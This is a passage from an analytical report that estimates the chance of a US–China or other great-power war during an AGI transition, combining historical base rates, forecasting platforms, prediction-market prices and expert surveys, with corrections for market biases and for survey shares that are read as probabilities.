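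Most of these studies test data on wars of every kind. Only two of the roughly 50 wars per century, or 4%, are great-power wars, so great-power war could have become far rarer without visibly changing the overall count.

### Which past wars are comparable?

The 2% rate is for much larger wars than most forecasting questions cover. Levy counted "general wars", which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and kill at least 1,000 soldiers per million people. The Korean War doesn't qualify, and neither would a war over Taiwan that killed 25,000 Americans and Chinese. Clare applied the 2% rate to wars with as few as 1,000 battle deaths.

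Wars on the Correlates of War list with major powers on both sides would be a closer match. By a rough count, there have been about ten since 1816, from the Crimean War to Korea, a rate of nearly 5% a year. At 5%, the chance of war within five years is 23%. But the chance of 73 peaceful years would be only about 2%, so for wars of this size the long peace is much stronger evidence of a decline. The longest earlier gap, between Waterloo and the Crimean War, lasted less than 40 years.

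Repeating Clare's steps with 5% as the unchanged rate and 1% as the reduced one gives the unchanged rate a weight of only 8%. The five-year risk is then about 6%, close to the just under 5% that his own inputs give. However, wars cluster, which makes long gaps between them more likely than the formula implies. Three of the ten began within about fourteen months in 1938–39.

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious reason to doubt that any of these wars is a good guide. Most political scientists think that two nuclear-armed states are much less likely to fight a war against each other, although such states still have crises and smaller clashes. The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia have both had nuclear weapons since 1949, and neither they nor any other pair of nuclear-armed great powers have fought an acknowledged war against each other. This is thin evidence, because even if the risk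 were 3.8% a year, there would have been a 5% chance of 77 years without such a war. A forecaster who considers only the nuclear age therefore has to rely mostly on theory.

The case that trade reduces the risk of war is weaker. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated that the growth of US–China trade had reduced the chance of conflict between the two countries by 27%, which would lower a 2% risk to about 1.5%. However, *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* applied an earlier analysis of lesser disputes to wars and found no clear effect of trade or alliances. Trade was also at a record high just before 1914.

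The number of great powers on the Correlates of War list has also fallen, from eight in 1914 to seven today, which reduces the number of pairs that could fight from 28 to 21. Ten of today's pairs are among the United States and its allies Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Fewer potential enemies should mean fewer wars, but Clauset warns against scaling the risk to the number of pairs, because they are not equally likely to fight and do not fight independently of each other. For example, the First World War began with Austria-Hungary and Serbia and drew in most of the great powers through their alliances.

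### From any pair to the United States and China

The base rate covers war between any great powers, so war between the United States and China accounts for only part of it. The four countries in Clare's definition make six pairs. If all six were equally likely to fight, the US–China share would be one-sixth.

Few people would accept that, given the dispute over Taiwan. The Metaculus forecasts from autumn 2025 provide a less arbitrary split. In the set that covered all four pairs, US–China and China–India were at 12% each, or about 1.4% a year, compared with 0.4% a year for US–Russia and 0.2% for China–Russia. US–China therefore makes up about two-fifths of the total, or nearly half with its mid-November forecast of 15% (1.8% a year). The table uses the one-sixth and two-fifths shares for a five-year window.

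| Assumption about the annual risk | Any pair | US–China, one-sixth share | US–China, two-fifths share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 2% | 9.6% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Clare's weighted average | 4.6% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Reduced, 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

All the US–China figures in the table are less than half of the 8.5% implied by the 15% forecast. Part of the gap exists because the definitions of war differ. The Metaculus question uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths, while the 2% rate counts general wars. The rest is presumably because the forecasters think the current rivalry is more dangerous than the average one between great powers.

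A narrower comparison supports that view. In *Destined for War*, the political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 (75%) ended in war. According to 80,000 Hours, most other analyses find a smaller effect. The result also depends on what counts as a power transition. Even if Allison's 75% were right, the annual risk would depend on the period it covers. It would be about 4.5% a year over 30 years, or about 1.4% a year over a century.

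## What do forecasting crowds and prediction markets say?

Forecasters who follow current events mostly see a higher risk of war than the historical record alone suggests. The largest crowd on Metaculus puts the risk of a US–China war at about 1.8% a year, and prices on prediction markets imply a risk of about 10% a year that China will invade Taiwan. Both figures need interpretation, because a crowd's number depends on the formula that combines the individual forecasts, and a contract's price depends partly on what traders could earn elsewhere.

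### How the platforms arrive at a number

Metaculus reports the median of each person's latest forecast, with more weight on recent forecasts. Under its published formula, the nth forecast, counting from the oldest, gets a weight proportional to e^√n. By mid-November 2025, 575 people had answered the question about a US–China war before 2035, but with that many forecasts, the newest 30 or so carry half the total weight. The 15% is therefore more up to date than an unweighted median would be, but it depends mainly on far fewer than 575 people.

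A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In December 2024 the median on the same question, by MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, was 9%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 5% to 20%. The ends of that range imply annual hazards of 0.5% and 2.2% over the ten years then remaining.

Good Judgment Open also relies on volunteers who forecast without trading, as did the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND repeatedly asked one Taiwan question, each time about the following six months. In the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, a forecast made on 25 November 2025 covered the period to 25 May 2026 and expired after a month, so people who stopped updating their forecasts soon stopped affecting the result. The initiative has since closed, but its old questions, such as *Will the Chinese People's Liberation Army invade Taiwan by May 31, 2021?* (2020), remain in a read-only archive.

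Sentinel is a small team of experienced forecasters who look for early signs of global catastrophes. With so few people, one member's opinion can move the average a long way, but the team can discuss the evidence before settling on numbers.

On the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts with each other rather than betting against a bookmaker, as Horvitz explains in *Can prediction markets create the future they predict?* (2026). The price of each $1 contract comes from an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, and a trade happens when two offers match. If traders dispute an outcome on Polymarket, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. The price of an invasion contract may therefore include some chance that voters count a lesser event, such as the seizure of an outlying island, as an invasion.

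Federal law lets the American regulator ban contracts that involve war. Kalshi's closest contract is probably the one in Octagon AI's *Will the US issue a Level 4 travel advisory for Taiwan?*, which does not mention war. Level 4, "do not travel", is the State Department's strongest warning. In April 2026, the best offers to buy and sell the contract for an advisory before 2027 were 18 and 19 cents. For an advisory before July 2026, they were 3.7 and 5.8 cents, so any probability from 3.7% to 5.8% would have been a fair reading of the market. The contract is an imperfect proxy for war because a threat of war or an epidemic could be enough for an advisory.

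Traders on Manifold use play money, and a formula quotes them a price even if nobody else wants to trade. Correcting a price they think is badly wrong earns them only points and reputation. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* resolves the same way as a Metaculus question on the invasion, so the two should give similar probabilities. When Manifold's price was 38%, a commenter pointed out that Metaculus forecasters gave only about 12% to an invasion by 2028. Two more years would probably raise that to about 20%, still far below Manifold's price.

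### The latest readings

Polymarket's main contract on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan covers the period to the end of 2026. Traders had exchanged $32 million on it by early June, according to Papermarket, which appears to copy Polymarket's prices. The contract for the end of 2027 had attracted only $916,064 when TradingPedia, a financial news site, reported a price of 15.5 cents later that month. The price had fallen to 13 cents by 29 July, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*

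Forecasters give blockades higher probabilities over long periods. In March 2025 the crowd forecast on Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) was apparently 40% for a blockade before 2030 and 60% before 2035. Polymarket's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?* is easier to satisfy, because stopping normal commercial traffic to the main ports or airports for 24 hours is enough.

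Two questions on Good Judgment Open concern smaller events. *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* concerns Taiwan and China and closed on 1 October 2026. *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2026) asks about an unauthorised landing of Chinese military personnel on the Pratas Islands, a remote Taiwanese-held atoll in the South China Sea.

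| Event | Source | Reading | Date | Forecasters or money traded | Implied annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China war before 2035 | MetaculusOutlooks and TomL | 15% | November 2025 | 575 people | 1.8% |
| US–China war before 2050 | Metaculus | 15% | November 2025 | 60 people | 0.7% |
| Active US–China warfare before 2027 | Metaculus | 2.5% | November 2025 | 294 people | 2.2% |
| Invasion by end of 2026 | Papermarket | 6% | June 2026 | $32 million | 10% |
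| Invasion by end of 2027 | Orrery | 13% | July 2026 | $16,400 in a day | 9% |
| Full-scale invasion before 2030 | Manifold | 32% | May 2026 | 938 traders, play money | 10% |
| Invasion by 2030 | Sentinel | 43% | Early 2025 | Small team | 11% |
| Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island within six months | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 1% | December 2025 | Not stated | 2% |
| Full-scale blockade before 2035 | Metaculus | 60% | March 2025 | Not stated | 9% |
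| Blockade by end of 2026 | Polymarket | 7% | June 2026 | $11,938 | 13% |
| Lethal Taiwan–China clash before October 2026 | Good Judgment Open | 16% | January 2026 | Not stated | 22% |
| Taiwan accuses China of a Pratas landing before 2027 | Good Judgment Open | 23% | March 2026 | Not stated | 28% |
| Level 4 travel advisory before 2027 | Octagon AI | 19% | April 2026 | $126,062 | 26% |

The forecasts of US–China war are almost a year old and predate the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. Even the latest invasion price dates from two months before The Straits Times reported that US officials thought an invasion before 2028 unlikely. A price of 13 cents is compatible with their view, since a 13% chance can reasonably be called unlikely.

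None of these figures is for a US–China clash. The one Beck reported, 8% over about two years, works out to about 4% a year, but it dates from around 2022. Sentinel's figure comes second-hand from a comment on Manifold, which also gave a range of 20% to 70%. The ends of that range imply annual hazards of about 5% and 22%, so even the members of one small team seem to have disagreed very widely.

The annual hazards for short questions are rough. If a price for the next seven months is two percentage points too high, the annual figure will be more than three points too high. The method also assumes constant risk, but forecasters may have good reason to think the next few months are safer than later years, because an invasion force would take time to assemble and satellites would probably detect the buildup.

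### Why prices can exceed what traders believe

In June 2026, a contract that would pay $1 if an invasion occurred by the end of 2027 cost 15.5 cents, and a contract that would pay $1 if it didn't cost 84.5 cents. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere could have turned 84.5 cents into 89.8 cents by the time the contract paid out, about a year and a half later. Betting against an invasion was therefore worthwhile only if she thought its probability was below 10.2%. A trader who believed it was 12% would have thought the 15.5-cent price too high but still had no reason to bet against an invasion.

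Buyers face the same cost of waiting, so they would pay 15.5 cents only if they believed an invasion was at least 16.5% likely. Anyone whose estimate is between 10.2% and 16.5% does better by staying out. The price alone does not show where in that range most traders' beliefs lie, but if the people betting against invasion set it, their beliefs are near the bottom.

The effect is smaller for contracts that end sooner, so it also distorts comparisons between years. The raw prices of 6% for the end of 2026 and 15.5% for the end of 2027 imply a chance of about 10% for 2027 alone, assuming no invasion before then. The same correction for a 4% return lowers the prices to 3.9% and 10.2%. The chance for 2027 alone then falls to between 6% and 7%, so about a third of the apparent risk in that year may only reflect the return traders expect for waiting.

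The correction is unnecessary if the platform pays traders to wait. Kalshi has paid interest on open positions, and in 2025 Polymarket introduced a yearly reward of 4% on positions in some of its long-running markets. It is unclear whether the contract on an invasion by the end of 2027 qualified. If it did, a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere loses nothing by holding it, and the 15.5% figure needs no adjustment for this reason.

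A second distortion is longshot bias, the tendency of bettors to overpay for unlikely outcomes. Economists have documented it in horse racing for decades. Some people enjoy a small chance of a big win, and anyone who bets against them has to risk a lot to gain a little. At a price of 6 cents, a trader who bets against an invasion risks 94 cents to win 6.

Other Polymarket contracts suggest that this bias can be substantial. When the invasion contract for the end of 2027 was at 15.5%, a contract on whether the US government would confirm the existence of aliens was at 9.5%, and traders had exchanged more than $53 million on it. If the real chance was 1%, anyone betting against confirmation could expect a profit of about 9%. Traders' need for a 4% yearly return could explain why they left that profit untaken only if the deadline were more than two years away. Some buyers may have hoped for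 a generous reading of the rules, but the example shows that heavy trading does not always bring the price of a very unlikely event down to a sensible level. In early June, traders also gave an American acquisition of Greenland before 2027 the same 6% chance as an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2026.

Longshot bias affects estimates of the total risk more than estimates of the difference between years. If it adds two percentage points to both invasion prices, the corrected prices are 4% and 13.5%, and the gap between them is still 9.5 points. The cost of waiting does change the gap, because that cost grows with time.

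Thin trading adds random error. On 29 July only $16,400 changed hands on the end-2027 contract, against $224,500 in visible offers, and Orrery advised readers to place little confidence in that day's one-point fall. Much larger swings can happen. The Rio Times' *US Strike on Colombia Odds Fall to 15.5%* (2026) described a drop from about 28% to 15.5% in a single day, when only about $7,500 changed hands and nobody reported a cause.

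The risk that a war would destroy the market pushes prices down, but this effect is much smaller for an invasion of Taiwan than for a nuclear war. On balance, the invasion prices are more likely to be too high than too low.

### Do the forecasts fit together?

If the annual risk is constant, the 15% chance of a US–China war before 2035 implies a chance of about 35% by 2050. The smaller crowd of 60 gave 15% by 2050, which implies about 6% before 2035 under the same assumption.

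Another small crowd's forecasts were close to that lower number. *US Says Will Use Nukes to Defend Taiwan?* (will_aldred, 2024) asked Metaculus users how likely a US–China war before 2035 would be if the United States officially threatened before 2030 to use nuclear weapons in Taiwan's defence, and how likely if it did not. In November 2025, the forecast from 22 people was 5% in both cases.

Together, the two forecasts determine an overall probability of war:

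P(war) = P(threat) × P(war if threat) + P(no threat) × P(war if no threat).

Two conditional forecasts of 5% imply a 5% overall chance of war, however likely the threat is, but the main question was at 15% that same month. Metaculus users gave the threat only a 3% chance, so even if it made war certain, the overall probability would be just 8%. It is also strange that the two conditional forecasts were equal, unless forecasters thought the threat would prevent war. A government would be most likely to make such a threat in a severe crisis, when war is already unusually likely. The 22 people may not have thought much about the condition.

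The larger crowd's forecast deserves more weight because the conditional question had few forecasts. Some of those may also have been old, since the question opened in April 2024. The 294 people who forecast active warfare before 2027 gave an annual hazard of 2.2%, close to the larger crowd's. The choice of crowd still matters because, over a five-year transition, the larger crowd's 15% before 2035 implies an 8.5% chance of war, while the conditional question's 5% implies about 3%. The lower figure is not far above the 1.9% that Clare's weighted base rate gave with a two-fifths US–China share.

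The estimated chance that a US–China war would become nuclear depends on the same choice. In November 2025, a crowd of 28 forecasters put the chance of a nuclear conflict between any of the United States, China and Taiwan before 2035 at 1.5%. This implies that at most about one US–China war in ten would become nuclear if the chance of such a war is 15%, or three in ten if it is 5%.

Another way to check the war forecast is to break it into steps. Around 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance to a full-scale Chinese invasion within ten years, and a 65% chance to an American military response if China invaded before 2035. Multiplying the two gives a 16% chance of both. The direct forecast of war before 2035 rose from 9% in December 2024 to 15% in November 2025.

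The numbers need not match exactly, because some American responses would not lead to 1,000 deaths in fighting between American and Chinese forces, and a war could begin without an invasion. If 60% of the responses led to a war by that definition, the 16% would fall to just under 10%. Metaculus users also gave a blockade about a 50% chance at the time. If one blockade in ten led to war without an invasion, that would add 5 points, bringing the total to about 15%. These assumptions are invented but reasonable, so the later forecast passes the test. The earlier one is harder to explain. Even if invasion were the only path to war, a total of 9% would require only a little more than half of American responses to lead to one.

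Manifold's price is harder to reconcile with the Metaculus forecast. Multiplying its 32% risk of an invasion before 2030 by the same 65% gives a 21% chance that American forces respond to an invasion by then. If 60% of those responses led to war, the chance of a US–China war before 2030 would be about 12%. That leaves only 3 points of the Metaculus forecast for the following five years and every other path to war. Either Manifold's traders think an invasion is much more likely than Metaculus users do, or betting with play money lets them overstate the risk.

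The RAND crowd and Polymarket's traders are even further apart. In December 2025, RAND's forecasters gave a 1% chance to an invasion, a blockade or an attack on Taiwan's main island within six months. About half a year later, Polymarket's traders gave a 6% chance to an invasion alone in the remaining seven months of 2026. RAND's question covered a much broader event, so it should have had the higher probability. An earlier round, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* (2024), ended at 0% with 82 forecasters.

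Two forecasts on Good Judgment Open don't suggest growing alarm, although the danger could have grown between the two readings. The forecast of a lethal clash fell by about 5 points in the month before its January reading, and the forecast of a Pratas landing fell by about 4 points in the month before March. Correcting for a 4% return lowers the market price to 3.9%, and longshot bias could plausibly explain much of the rest.

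A reasonable range for the annual risk of invasion is therefore about 3% to 6.5%. The lower figure comes from the Metaculus forecast of 25% within ten years, and the higher from Polymarket's corrected prices for 2027. Over a five-year transition, these rates give a 13% to 29% chance of invasion. If the United States responds 65% of the time and 60% of its responses lead to war, the chance of a US–China war by this path is between 5% and 11%. The direct forecast of 8.5% is within that range.

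### Is 2027 special?

Market prices give little support to the idea that 2027 is the most dangerous year. In June 2026, Polymarket's traders put the risk of invasion in 2027 alone at about 10%. Combining their price with Manifold's 32% for an invasion before 2030 leaves about 20% for 2028 and 2029 together, or about 10% a year. The comparison is rough because it combines a real-money market with a play-money one.

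The travel-advisory contracts in Octagon AI usefully cover several dates in a single market. In April 2026 their prices implied about a 19% chance of an advisory before 2027, 38% before 2028 and 51% before 2030. If there was no advisory in 2026, the chance of one during 2027 was 23% (19/81). The annual rate was about 26% for the rest of 2026 and about 11% for 2028 and 2029. These traders considered 2026 at least as dangerous as 2027 and saw the risk falling after that.

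The end-2027 contract also expires just before the Taiwanese presidential election of January 2028, so it doesn't cover China's reaction to the result. For a transition to AGI that lasts into the 2030s, the longer-term Metaculus and Manifold questions are more useful, even though forecasters don't bet real money on them.

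## What do scholars and security practitioners say?

Scholars of international relations, former officials and think-tank analysts have answered several surveys about war over Taiwan or between great powers. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of the experts who answered an Atlantic Council survey in late 2025 expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who expected an attack, so it is not directly comparable with the 25% probability that Metaculus users had given a full-scale invasion over a similar period.

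### A poll of scholars

The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, an American university, polls scholars who teach or research international relations in the United States. For the *TRIP Snap Poll 17 Report*, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2022) contacted 4,598 of these scholars between 10 and 14 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and 866 replied. Asked whether China would "use military force against the territory of Taiwan or Taiwanese military forces" in the next year, 7.2% answered yes, 70.8% answered no and 22.1% did not know.

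Seven of the 170 East Asia specialists (4.1%) expected China to use force, compared with 8.0% of the other scholars. The order of the questions may have affected the answers. TRIP asked half of the scholars whether an attack had become more or less likely in the past month before asking whether they expected China to use force, and asked the other half afterwards. The share answering yes was 8.6% in one half and 5.7% in the other, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

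That question was only about Taiwan. Another question in the poll came closer to great-power war. The scholars rated how likely Russia was to use conventional weapons against NATO countries in the next month, from 0 (definitely not) to 10 (definitely). The median answer was 2, but it rose to 7 when they imagined that NATO had imposed a no-fly zone over Ukraine.

The answers show that these scholars thought a no-fly zone would make a Russian attack on NATO much more likely. But a 2 on this scale probably doesn't mean a 20% chance. A 20% risk every month would mean a 93% chance of an attack within a year, which few of them can have believed.

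### Why a share is not a probability

Suppose everyone in a survey thinks a war has a 45% chance of happening. If the question is whether they expect the war, they should all answer no, and the result is 0%. If new events raise everyone's estimate by only 10 percentage points, to 55%, they should all answer yes, and the result is 100%.

A share does put some limits on what respondents believe on average. Suppose that people answer yes if they think an event is more than 50% likely and no otherwise. If a share s answers yes, the average probability is lowest when those people are all just above 50% and everyone else is at zero. It is highest when the first group is at 100% and everyone else is at 50%. The average therefore lies between

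s/2 and (1 + s)/2.

If 40% of respondents expect a war, their average probability could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. If 70% expect it, the range is 35% to 85%. The range is always 50 points wide, however many people answer the survey.

If more than half of respondents say they expect a war, the median respondent thinks war is more likely than not. But this depends on how people interpret the question, since some might say they "expect" a war that they consider only 30% likely.

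In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected a related error in its report of early results from LEAP, its panel of AI experts. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the closest to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who was sure what 2030 would look like could also have answered 23% if she expected the panel to disagree about which description fit best. The institute reworded the result after readers pointed this out.

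### The Atlantic Council's surveys

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has run four annual surveys on what the world will look like in ten years. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues reported the first in *Welcome to 2033*. The second had nearly 300 respondents (Atlantic Council, *The Global Foresight 2024 survey*, 2024). In the third, the Council asked for the first time whether there would be another world war, defined as a multifront conflict among great powers (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, *Welcome to 2035*, 2025).

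| Survey date | Respondents | Agree that China will try to take Taiwan by force | Of which strongly agree | Expect a world war | Expect nuclear weapons to be used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | 167 | 70% | 12% | Not asked | 31% |
| Late 2023 | Nearly 300 | 50% | 15% | Not asked | 37% |
| November–December 2024 | 357 | 65% | 15% | 40% | 48% |
| November–December 2025 | 447 | 70% | 21% | Just over 40% | 22% |

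In their latest report, Aylward and colleagues infer that an attack is becoming more likely because the share for Taiwan rose from 50% to 65% and then to 70% over two years. But the share was also 70% in 2022, before falling to 50%. The latest rise of five points is small enough to be chance even if both groups were random samples of experts, which they were not. The rise in strong agreement from 15% to 21% is slightly better evidence of growing concern.

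Some of the earlier increase came from people making up their minds. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, agreement rose by 15 points but disagreement fell by only six, from 30% to 24%, so the share of respondents who took neither side must have fallen by nine points.

The nuclear column shows how unstable these shares can be. The share of respondents who expected someone to use a nuclear weapon fell from 48% to 22% in one year. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist quoted in the report, suggests that respondents may have become less worried about Russia using one in Ukraine. Their beliefs could still have changed only slightly. If 26 out of every 100 people lowered their estimates from 55% to 45% and nobody else changed theirs, the share would fall by 26 points and the average probability by only 2.6 points.

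The shares expecting a world war imply only that the median respondent thinks one is less likely than not within ten years. In the 2025 survey, 43% of those who expected one, or about 18% of all respondents, thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. The historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow, whom Aylward and colleagues cite, estimated the probability directly. In 2024 he put the chance of "worldwide warfare" at 20–30%.

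Even when read correctly, the Taiwan result implies a higher risk than the crowd forecasts. If the median respondent thinks China is more likely than not to attack within ten years, the implied annual risk is at least 6.7%, slightly above the 3% to 6.5% suggested by Metaculus and the corrected Polymarket prices. The Council's wording might include a blockade or the seizure of a small island, which would explain part of the difference.

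The Council also asked about war between Russia and NATO, which would very probably involve the United States. The share of respondents who expected a direct conflict within ten years rose from 29% in the 2023 survey to 45% in 2024, a much larger change than chance would normally produce.

In the latest survey, 58% of respondents also expected AGI by 2036, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task". The survey doesn't show that many of them expect a world war during the transition to AGI. The share that expects AGI and the share that expects a world war add up to roughly 100%, so the two groups may barely overlap. Even respondents who expect both may think the war will come first, for reasons unrelated to AI.

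### "Possible", "likely" and "moderate"

Other surveys ask respondents to choose verbal ratings such as "possible" or "likely". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, polled 64 experts on China and Taiwan between 10 August and 8 September 2022, during the crisis that followed Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island. Asked about an amphibious invasion within ten years, 63% called it possible, 27% unlikely and 8% likely. More of them expected a deliberate use of force short of invasion, such as a blockade, which 52% thought likely or very likely.

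At about the same time, 70% of the Atlantic Council's respondents agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force. The CSIS question covered a narrower event and its respondents were specialists, but the answer options probably matter just as much. Someone who thinks an invasion has a 40% or even a 55% chance can call it possible. If she is asked whether she agrees that it will happen, she has to choose a side or say she does not know.

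Nobody can convert "possible" into a reliable number. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If an expert in the CSIS poll used "possible" to mean anything from 10% to 50% over ten years, the annual risk could be from 1% to 6.7%.

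CSIS ran another poll, of 52 experts from the United States and 35 from Taiwan, between 28 November and 15 December 2023. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) report that about 80% thought a blockade involving heavy use of force was likely within five years if Beijing's goal was to force immediate unification. Just 23% of the American experts thought even a distant blockade was likely if Beijing wanted only to punish or coerce Taiwan.

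The headline "80% of experts expect a blockade" would therefore be wrong, because it omits the condition that Beijing wants immediate unification. Readers could also easily mistake the share of experts for a probability. Estimating the overall risk of a blockade also requires the probability that Beijing adopts that goal.

Only 13% of the American experts and 6% of the Taiwanese experts thought China's 2027 military modernisation target would affect its choice between a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion. Most in both groups, 67% of the Americans and 57% of the Taiwanese, thought a crisis in the Taiwan Strait was likely in 2024.

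The questions changed too much between the two surveys to show whether experts had become more worried. CSIS's *Surveying the Experts*, published in January 2026, covered US–China relations as a whole. About 8% of the experts expected the relationship to become either much more cooperative or much more antagonistic within a year. A war would presumably count as much more antagonistic, which means few of the experts can have thought one likely in 2026.

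The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) uses broad categories to rate both the likelihood of a conflict and its impact on US interests. In its November 2024 survey, 680 experts gave intensified Chinese military and economic pressure on Taiwan a "moderate" likelihood and a "high" impact for 2025. The survey item referred only to pressure that could lead to a severe crisis involving the United States, which could end without fighting, but the Taipei Times (2025) reported the result as a moderate likelihood of a cross-strait war.

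A year later, more than 600 experts assessed 30 possible conflicts for 2026. They gave a crisis between China and Taiwan a chance of 50% or higher, according to CFR. They weren't necessarily more worried than the previous group, because that range seems to include conflicts rated "moderate".

The rating also doesn't contradict the market prices of 6% for an invasion and 7% for a blockade by the end of 2026, because a crisis could consist only of large exercises and threats. The experts placed 28 of the 30 conflicts at 50% or higher, so the category hardly distinguishes between them. If the probabilities were well calibrated, we would expect at least 14 of the 28 to occur or escalate in 2026.

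Many of the conflicts were already under way, so the number of high ratings is less surprising. CFR says the survey is meant to help American policymakers decide which conflicts to try to prevent. Rough categories may be enough for that, but they are of little use for calculating an annual hazard. CFR surveys its experts every November, so the ratings for 2027 are not yet available.

### Who is asked, and who answers

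TRIP is the only one of these bodies that tries to survey a whole profession. Its 2022 poll had a response rate of 19%. In July 2024, only 379 of 5,087 scholars (7.5%) responded to another poll, according to the TRIP Project. An earlier TRIP poll asked about the probability of war between the United States and other major powers. It had 1,395 respondents, according to the Carnegie Corporation, which funded it.

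A low response rate doesn't bias a poll if those who reply have the same views as those who don't. In 2022 the respondents were similar to all American scholars of international relations in the type of university they worked at, but 42% were full professors, compared with 34% of the profession. Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues could make this comparison because they knew the job titles of people who had not replied, but they didn't know those people's views on Taiwan. If scholars who worry about war are more likely to answer a poll about it, the results will be too high.

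The other bodies choose whom to invite. The Atlantic Council drew its respondents from its own international networks (*Global Foresight 2025*, 2025). In its latest survey, 231 of 447 respondents were US citizens, two were from Taiwan and one was from China (*Global Foresight 2036*, 2026). About three-quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50. Among respondents from the Global South, 48% expected a world war, compared with 40% of the others.

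Results from small subgroups can be misleading. In the Atlantic Council's first survey, 88% of the roughly 26 government employees expected China to use force against Taiwan. By contrast, none of the 28 former senior US officials in the CSIS poll of August and September 2022 called an invasion likely or very likely, although their question was narrower and they could choose "possible".

The choice of experts also affects estimates of whether the United States would defend Taiwan. Virtually all the American experts in the CSIS survey of late 2023 were at least moderately confident that it would intervene against an invasion. A survey by Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, found widespread disagreement among experts about what Washington would do. Metaculus users put the probability at 65%, between what the two surveys suggest. Replacing 65% with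 90%, to reflect the CSIS group's confidence, would make the estimated chance of war through this path more than a third higher.

Questionnaires can also lack an answer that fits what an expert believes. Defense Priorities asked how many American troops would die if the United States defended Taiwan, and the lowest option was "thousands". An expert who expected a brief clash with 200 American deaths could not answer accurately.

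Chinese experts are almost absent from the American surveys. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy surveyed dozens of senior experts about the external dangers facing China in 2026 and listed the Taiwan Strait first among ten risks. This suggests experts on both sides take the danger seriously, but a ranking does not show how likely they think a war is.

### Surveys that ask for probabilities

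A few surveys avoid confusing shares with probabilities by asking each person for a probability. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), researchers interviewed and surveyed 110 experts on nuclear issues and 41 superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate forecasting records. They asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, a century after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In an email quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New report on nuclear risk* (2024), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who took part in the research, called it the largest systematic survey of experts on nuclear risk.

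The experts' median estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Over about 21 years, these imply annual risks of 0.24% and 0.05%, or 1.2% and 0.2% over a five-year transition. Asking only whether people expected a catastrophe would have hidden the fivefold gap between the groups, because nearly everyone would presumably have answered no.

The gap may come partly from how people enter each group. Someone who thinks nuclear war is a serious danger is more likely to spend a career studying it. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolved within about a year, and that skill may not carry over to a rare event decades away. A summary of *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* acknowledges that the expert sample was not ideal either, since few of the experts had government or military backgrounds. The public's estimate was about twice the experts'.

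The two groups also disagreed about the value of safety reviews that look for ways a nuclear weapon could be launched by accident. The experts thought these reviews would reduce the risk by 20%, and the superforecasters thought 10%.

An earlier forecasting tournament, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), found a smaller gap between experts and superforecasters for a much worse event: a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that nuclear experts gave such a catastrophe a median probability of 8% by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 4%. Those figures imply about 0.11% and 0.05% a year.

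The superforecasters gave nearly the same annual risk to 800 million deaths as to 10 million. Taken literally, this means that almost every nuclear war that killed 10 million people would kill a tenth of humanity. They may have thought the danger would grow after 2045, and the two groups probably did not have the same members. But the similarity also suggests that people struggle to adjust their estimates to the size of the event when risks are this small.

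These estimates are for nuclear catastrophe, which is not the same as great-power war. India and Pakistan could cause a nuclear catastrophe, and two great powers could fight without using nuclear weapons. But the experts in the 2024 study considered Russia and NATO the most dangerous pair, with a 26% chance of being responsible if a catastrophe occurred. Multiplying this by their 5% estimate for any nuclear catastrophe by 2045 gives a 1.3% chance of one between Russia and NATO. That is a rough minimum for the chance they would give to a Russia–NATO war, because most such wars might kill far fewer people. Metaculus users give a 9% chance of a US–Russia war before 2050, well above this minimum. If both numbers were right, about one such war in seven would end in a nuclear catastrophe.

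## What do financial prices and risk indexes show?

Economists also measure the danger of war without asking anyone for a forecast. Some count how often geopolitical threats appear in newspapers, and others study the prices of assets that would lose value in a war. An analyst can convert an asset's price into a probability of war if they know what the asset would be worth in peace and in war, but they can't do this with a newspaper index.

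### Indexes built from newspapers

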